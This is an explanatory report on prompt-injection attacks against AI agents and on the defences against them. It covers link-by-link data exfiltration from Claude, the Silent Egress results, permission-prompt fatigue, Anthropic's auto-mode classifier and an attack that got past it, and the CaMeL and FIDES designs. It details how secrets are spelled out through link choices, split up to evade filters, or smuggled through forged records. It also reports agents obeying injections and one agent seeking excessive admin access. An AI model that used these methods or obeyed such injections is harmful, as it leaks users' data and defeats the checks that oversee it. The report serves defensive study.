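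In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how to exploit the permission to follow links in fetched pages. Willison (2026) describes the attack, in which instructions on a fake website directed Claude to find the user's profile by navigating letter by letter. Each page had a link for every possible next letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, employer and home city by following these links. The site showed these instructions only to Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing unusual.

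The blogger dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, estimates the size of this leak. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each click conveyed up to 4.75 bits. The three facts totaled roughly 30 characters, so leaking them took about 30 requests and conveyed at most 143 bits. Caching and banning repeat requests wouldn't have helped, because every page in the chain had a new address.

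An independent index would have made this version of the attack much harder. Paul's server could create each page when Claude requested it, but an index includes only pages that a crawler recorded before the attack. Covering every possible five-letter sequence would take more than 14 million pages, so the attacker would have to go back to a fixed set, such as one page for each of 27 characters in each of 30 positions. That set has only 810 pages, so an index alone would not have stopped a determined attacker from learning the same three facts.

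Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow links in pages it has fetched. An attacker's page can therefore no longer supply the addresses Claude chooses from. The change also prevents Claude from using this tool to click through a multi-page manual unless the user or the search tool provides each address.

### Network rules compared with instructions to the model

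*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) compared restrictions on network requests with written warnings to the model. The researchers built an agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and asked it to summarise web pages. The software automatically added each page's title, description and text to the model's input. The researchers also placed a secret in the input, and the page material included an instruction to send that secret to a server they controlled.

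The experiment varied where the instruction appeared on the page, whether the page came through a redirect, and whether the agent had to send the secret whole or in four pieces. Each combination had 30 runs, for a total of 480. The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of them (88%), and in 95% of those cases the answer the user saw looked harmless. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with ordinary pages, so the injections caused the leaks.

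Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The server received at least one request in 238 of the 240 runs with a whole secret and in 185 of the 240 with a split one. But each request contained only four characters, so a filter looking for complete passwords could easily miss it. The letter-by-letter attacks on ChatGPT and Claude use even smaller pieces.

The study's measurements of how much split data leaked are less reliable. Lan and colleagues report that the first request contained sensitive data in 26.3% of the split runs, but that the first three requests did in only 15.8%. By their definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first.

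They then tested defences on one of the easiest attacks, with a whole secret and no redirect, using 30 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the developer's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
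| Blocklist of suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

In the allowlist test, the agent obeyed the injection in every run, and software outside the model blocked every request. Any working allowlist would have done the same, because the researchers chose a server that was obviously not on the list. They did not test whether data could leak through an approved service that forwards or stores it, as happened in EchoLeak and the Cowork leak.

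The blocklist deserves less confidence because an attacker could evade it by choosing a different address. Lan and colleagues call it redirect detection, but it looked for features such as unusual domain endings and words like "steal" or "collect" in the address. With the filter for random-looking text, the agent stopped trying to send data. The researchers suggest that it avoided random-looking values because the filter was active. But a filter that only inspects finished requests shouldn't change what the model attempts, so something else in the setup may have differed.

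The study used a small model with easy access to the secret, so 88% is a poor estimate for current products. The study is more useful for comparing persuading a model with restricting its network access. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that even a well-written warning can be fragile. A confidentiality rule that covered secrets "in any form" lowered the leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but when the rule listed specific forbidden behaviours without that general phrase, the rate was 48.8%.

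*The Framing Gap* also found no leaks in 48 valid trials of the ChatGPT product, although the same attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against a model reached through the API. Restrictions on web addresses could explain part of the difference, but the researchers couldn't see inside the product and don't attribute the result to any safeguard. With 48 trials, the true leak rate could be as high as about 6%.

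### Uneven adoption

A check protects only the parts of a product that use it. OpenAI's first image check was missing from the iPhone and Mac apps, and Deep Research could open addresses without a comparable check. Rehberger expects this to remain a problem because a developer who adds a feature may not know that the company already has a safeguard for it.

Anthropic's Cowork similarly applies its network restrictions to code running in the virtual machine, but Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that the web search and web fetch tools bypass them. Anthropic documents this, but a company that sets up an allowlist could easily assume it covers every request the agent makes.

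The leak can also start in a program other than the agent. In May 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. A message could contain an external image, and opening the message sent data to the attacker. The data could include links that let anyone who has them download the user's files.

Companies also disagree about what counts as a flaw. When a researcher reported that Antigravity could leak data through images, Google replied that this was intended behaviour. Google later listed data theft through the tool's browser agent on its security site as a known issue it was working to fix.

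### The cost of warnings

OpenAI's check relies on the user when an address is not in the index and the agent can't use another site. The user sees the address and a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. This gives a careful user a real chance to stop a theft. But in ShadowLeak the data was encoded in Base64 and the address appeared to belong to a human resources service, so many people would have seen nothing wrong with it.

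People read warnings less carefully when they see them often. Anthropic found that users of its agents approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 93% figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, but people who keep approving harmless requests learn to approve without reading.

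Suppose an agent fetches 200 addresses a week and 5% are missing from the index. If the software asked the user about each one, the user would see 520 warnings a year. If one of those warnings were for a real attack, the other 519 would be false alarms. A larger index would reduce false alarms, but would probably also contain more pages that an attacker could use to spell out stolen data, with each page standing for a letter.

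OpenAI rejects strict lists of approved sites for the same reason, since they would interrupt people so often that people would learn to click through the warnings. Telling the agent to look elsewhere avoids the interruption, but the agent then can't open a page that no crawler could have seen, such as a document a colleague shared an hour ago.

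## What other limits reduce the damage from a successful attack?

A check on web addresses doesn't stop an injection from making an agent delete files, pay an invoice or email a stranger, since the agent can do these things without fetching a page. To limit that damage, developers can give the agent less access, have a person or a classifier review its actions, or settle what it will do before it reads any outside text.

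### Giving the agent less access

A browsing agent can work in a browser where the user is not logged in to anything. The redirects that LayerX and Trail of Bits used to reach private accounts would then have led only to a login page. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends this setup for research agents. The agent can still leak anything the user typed into the request, and a false page can still mislead it. Without logins, the agent can't bank or read email for the user, which rules out many of the tasks people want a browsing agent for.

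Per-site permissions are less restrictive. The user might let the agent use a travel account but not a mailbox, so an injection in a hotel review couldn't reach the user's email. The software must apply the rule after every redirect, or an attacker could use a redirect to get around it. The permission also gives no protection within an approved site. An agent with permission to use a mailbox will read the attacker's email, and it may be able to send mail from the same page.

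A read-only credential is a password or access token that lets its holder view data but not change it. The service rejects any request from the agent to delete a file or make a payment. The agent can still leak data if it has a way to send it out, such as the web addresses in the previous section. The user also has to make every change by hand, and someone has to set up the credential correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but an action classifier stopped it.

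A sandbox limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. If the sandbox has no flaws, it protects everything outside it. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing permitted functions. If the sandbox allows outgoing email, a hijacked agent can email private data. A hijacked coding agent can also write malicious code into its project, and that code can do harm if a developer later runs it outside the sandbox.

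Sandboxes take work to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new capability needs its own configuration, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Some products leave the sandbox off by default. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* gives the example of OpenClaw, whose documentation says its optional sandbox limits access to files and processes but is not a perfect security boundary.

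### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts or turns off live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An agent therefore can't leak a secret by encoding it in its choice of public pages, which is still possible under the ordinary URL check.

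The protection is weaker for connected apps. An organisation's administrators can keep some apps available for important work and choose which actions each one allows. If they allow an app to send messages, an attacker may be able to leak data through it with an injection. Stored pages can also contain injections that distort an answer.

With this mode on, users lose most of the features that make ChatGPT an agent. OpenAI recommends the mode for a small group of people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it.

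### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two is a guide to which abilities an agent can safely combine. It lists three risky properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of harm, since property C includes deleting files and making payments as well as sending data out.

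The rule works well for the inbox attack, because an agent that can read and send the user's email has all three properties. Meta suggests letting the agent send only to trusted recipients, or only after the user checks the draft. An injection might still hijack the agent, but the user's messages wouldn't reach the attacker unless the user approved the email. The user would still get summaries and most of the help with replies.

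Now suppose the agent can only read the inbox and write summaries. It has properties A and B but not C, so it satisfies the rule. It could still obey the marketing email from the Gray Swan competition and leave the contract deadline out of its summary. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer and classes this as a less serious outcome. However, missing the deadline could harm some users more than a leaked inbox would.

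Another weakness is that the rule applies to one session at a time. Meta allows an agent to start a new session with an empty context, which removes everything it read before from the model's input. But if a malicious file had already planted an attacker's text in the agent's memory, as in Radware's attack on ChatGPT, the new session could begin with that text even if it reads only trusted documents. To prevent this, the software would have to treat any memory saved after the agent reads untrusted content as untrusted too.

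### Asking the user

User confirmation is supposed to guarantee that no important action happens without a person's consent. But Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, compared with 93% in its earlier figures. The approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous requests users would miss.

In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

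The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. That could make the 13.6% too low. The fall during a session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who saw the most prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

People pay more attention to larger and less frequent decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Products could therefore ask less often, and only about actions that matter. Tallam and Miller propose that an agent read ordinary data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before changing something in the user's own workspace, and get stronger approval for payments, outgoing email and anything irreversible. Similarly, OpenAI runs the small applications that ChatGPT can build in a sandbox that asks for the user's consent when it detects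 unexpected communication.

Too many permission prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Even careful users can approve the wrong action if the attack has corrupted the information they see. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI on a malicious change to a software project. False records in the change's description led the agents to act as if they had already reviewed harmless code. All three asked the user before accepting the change, but the reasoning they displayed made it look safe. The user could have discovered the attack only by checking the code outside the agent, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

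### How auto mode works

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automated checks. In Claude Code, it works as follows:

1. When a tool returns outside content, such as a web page or a file, a prompt injection probe scans it. If the content looks like an attack, the probe adds a warning to the agent's input. The agent still receives the content.
2. The agent proposes an action. The software immediately allows low-risk ones, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder.
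3. An action classifier, which is another language model, checks the remaining actions. A fast first pass decides whether an action might be dangerous, and a slower second pass reasons about any that it flags.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the outside content or the agent's own explanations. This prevents injected instructions from reaching the classifier directly and prevents a hijacked agent's explanations from influencing its decision. However, the classifier may be unable to tell where a detail came from. If the agent proposes canceling a job, for example, the classifier can't check whether the job's name came from a reliable search or was made up.

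Auto mode offers no strict guarantee, because its decisions come from models that make mistakes. When Anthropic first described it, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, though an agent blocked by mistake would usually only need to try again.

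Anthropic later worked with the safety company Apollo Research to find weaknesses in the classifier. After improvements, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets to an outside service. This rule works only if the classifier recognises such an action.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but notes that 11% of the commands still got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

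### Do the two layers fail independently?

Anthropic argues that the two layers strengthen each other, but how much the second layer adds depends on which attacks it misses:

share that both miss = share the probe misses × share of those that the classifier also misses

Suppose that each layer misses 5% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, the classifier also misses 5% of the attacks that get past the probe, so 0.25% of all attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 5% get past both and the second layer adds nothing. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the misses raises the share that gets past both to about 0.7%, nearly three times the figure for unrelated misses.

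Two layers can easily share a weakness. Suppose neither layer can detect a certain kind of attack, which makes up 4% of all attacks, and each independently misses about 1% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 5% of attacks, and the pair misses about 4%. An attacker who discovered the shared weakness would use only that kind of attack and get past both layers every time.

Anthropic's experiment with testers allows a rough check on a different pair, a person and a classifier. Auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%). They caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), so the commands that were hard for the classifier were also harder for people. If the misses had been unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The difference is small mainly because the testers caught too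 few commands to add much to the classifier.

Choi and colleagues found a much larger shared weakness in two publicly available defences, a filter that inspects incoming content and a reviewer that checks actions. They tested each on 108 attacks that used false data and contained no command. The filter caught none, although it caught 35% of ordinary injected instructions. The reviewer allowed 94, so using both defences would still have let those 94 attacks (87%) through.

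Both defences failed because there was no injected command for the filter to find, and the agent was still doing the task the user had requested, so its actions seemed appropriate to the reviewer. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer reads the agent's full context, and the 108 attacks did not test auto mode. But the same problem could affect auto mode, since its classifier also judges whether an action fits the user's request.

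Tests of the complete system are more informative than multiplying the layers' separate miss rates, because they already include any overlap in what the layers miss. Auto mode did very well in such tests, including one in which all 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios failed. That result applies only to the attacks tested, which did not include one that Johann Rehberger published in August 2026 against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that this attack worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, but they show that an attack can get past the whole system.

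Willison (2026) adds that in a few runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. He later agreed with a reader that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker's site. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping passwords and keys out of it. These measures limit the harm even when both of auto mode's layers fail.

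### Planning before reading

An agent is easier to protect if outside text can't influence its plan. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system called CaMeL that works this way. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

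1. A trusted model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text with its source.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The software gives the address the same label as the email, because the address came from it.
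5. Before sending the reminder, the software checks a policy. If the user already trusts this address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the software can ask the user.

The separation between the two models comes from a design Willison proposed in 2023. This separation prevents an email from adding actions to the program. If the user asks only for a summary of the inbox, the program contains no command to send mail, so a hidden instruction to forward messages has no effect. But separation alone would not protect the reminder to Bob, because an injection could make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to prevent that.

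CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside text can't add an action to the program or send data anywhere the policies forbid, even if neither model resists an injection. The guarantee depends on the software tracking every label correctly and on someone writing good policies for every tool and keeping them up to date. It also assumes the user's request is trustworthy, so it gives no protection if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request.

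*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system developed by Microsoft researchers. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When data is combined, the labels are combined too. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

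FIDES lets the main model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text. If the next step depends on what the text says, a second model without tools can answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. The attacker can make that answer false but can't use it to send the main model an instruction.

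### What separation costs

Systems like these are secure partly because they can do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who constrain agents to "prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

Debenedetti and colleagues originally reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. A revised version of their paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which keeps the usual step-by-step way of working, completed 59, and few attacks succeeded against it. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It succeeded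 in 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with its policies on, about half its rate with them off.

These tests used different models and setups, which may explain some of the gap. The drop in completed tasks also depends on the type of task, and is largest when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do next, such as a file that says which bill to pay. Costa and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

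| Type of work | Tasks where the next step depends on the data | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost about 46 percentage points in banking and Slack, where many tasks depend on untrusted data, but only 16 in office work. In travel, the policies allowed most of the necessary tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the label checks did not reduce an ordinary agent's performance. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o had trouble working with stored text it couldn't read. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models can therefore recover some of the lost performance, but not on tasks that the policies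 forbid.

With the policies on, Costa and colleagues found that none of the attacks they tested succeeded. AgentDojo counted three as successful, but the researchers checked them by hand and concluded that they had failed.

Garby and colleagues tried to reduce the loss in task performance by letting the program mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. Their agent performed about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They also gave a computer-checked proof that their software tracks labels correctly. The proof doesn't guarantee that a program marks only safe data as acceptable, and both successful attacks exploited this gap.

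### Attacks that the labels don't stop

In both attacks, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent did what the user requested. Blocking every payment based on an untrusted file would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have blocked payments based on genuine files. Garby and colleagues note that the same kind of case remains in the results of several similar systems and regard it as a limit of the whole approach.

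False content can also do harm without triggering any action. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the second model produce an empty summary. The program still sends the summary to the right person, so every label check passes. A false product review could lead a user to choose a bad product. A policy can require trustworthy sources for important decisions, but it can't verify that an individual statement is true.

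The 108 attacks by Choi and colleagues gave agents false content and misled them about its source. An attacker can imitate the records an agent's software produces, so that a stranger's comment appears to come from a project's maintainer. The agent then continues with the user's task but relies on false information. Against a GPT-5.2 agent with no added defence, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injected instructions.

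Separating the two models reduced the success rate only to 25.0%, because the second model could still extract the false value. CaMeL's normal policies reduced it only to 23.1%, because a software error removed the labels from some data. CaMeL's strict setting stopped all 108 attacks. Careful label tracking can therefore prevent even some attacks that contain no command, although Choi and colleagues warn that such detailed tracking often makes an agent less useful.

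Another defence, which needs fewer resources, is to add a random code that an attacker can't predict to the names of the data fields. In a separate test on six models, this reduced the success rate of false records from 31–43% to at most 3%. OpenAI's Atlas browser already uses random codes for the buttons and links on a page. The method doesn't work for ordinary prose, which has no named fields.

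Labels can also miss indirect leaks. Suppose a program changes a public value from "yes" to "no" only if the user's bank balance is below a certain amount. If the value stays "yes", the balance must be at least that amount, but Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL still labelled the value as public. An attacker who could make the program run repeatedly might learn the whole balance one bit at a time. FIDES's guarantee excludes such leaks by design, because preventing all of them would block too many useful actions. The proof by Garby and colleagues covers them, except for what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes.

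### Extending the design to computer use

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that uses a screen. A tool for sending email has a clear purpose, but a mouse click could close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Most agents therefore look at the screen before each action, and an injection could change the plan each time they look.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the trusted model write the entire plan before anything appears on the screen. The plan includes branches for different situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A second model looks at the screen, reports whether a condition is true and finds the position of a button. The software then follows the matching branch. These plans have an average of 40 branches, compared with four in the plans CaMeL needs for AgentDojo.

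The researchers report that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. The protected agent completed 62 of them when it could try five different plans and only the best result counted, and 31 (28%) when it had one plan. A real user would not usually have an automatic way to tell which of five attempts had worked, and some failed attempts could leave unwanted changes behind.

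Stronger models should improve these results, because the quality of the plan mattered more than which model processed the screen. The agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens with the defence as without it, a moderate increase in computing.

An injection can't add a new action to the plan, but it can influence which branch the software follows. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one test, the agent clicked on an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice, which took it to a site chosen by the attacker. The click was permitted because the plan already included a step for closing cookie notices.

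CaMeL's policies are difficult to use here because the software receives only the position of a click, not its meaning. Foerster and colleagues instead compared the screenshot with the page's code and used another model to check the result. Each check stopped some attacks, but attackers could get around both, and stricter checks interfered with more legitimate tasks. The possible harm depends on what the plan contains. If the user asked the agent to find a recipe, a false cookie notice might take it to the wrong site, but no branch of the plan would make a payment. If the user asked it to pay a bill, the plan would have to include a payment, and an attacker who could deceive the second model at the right steps might be able to redirect the money.
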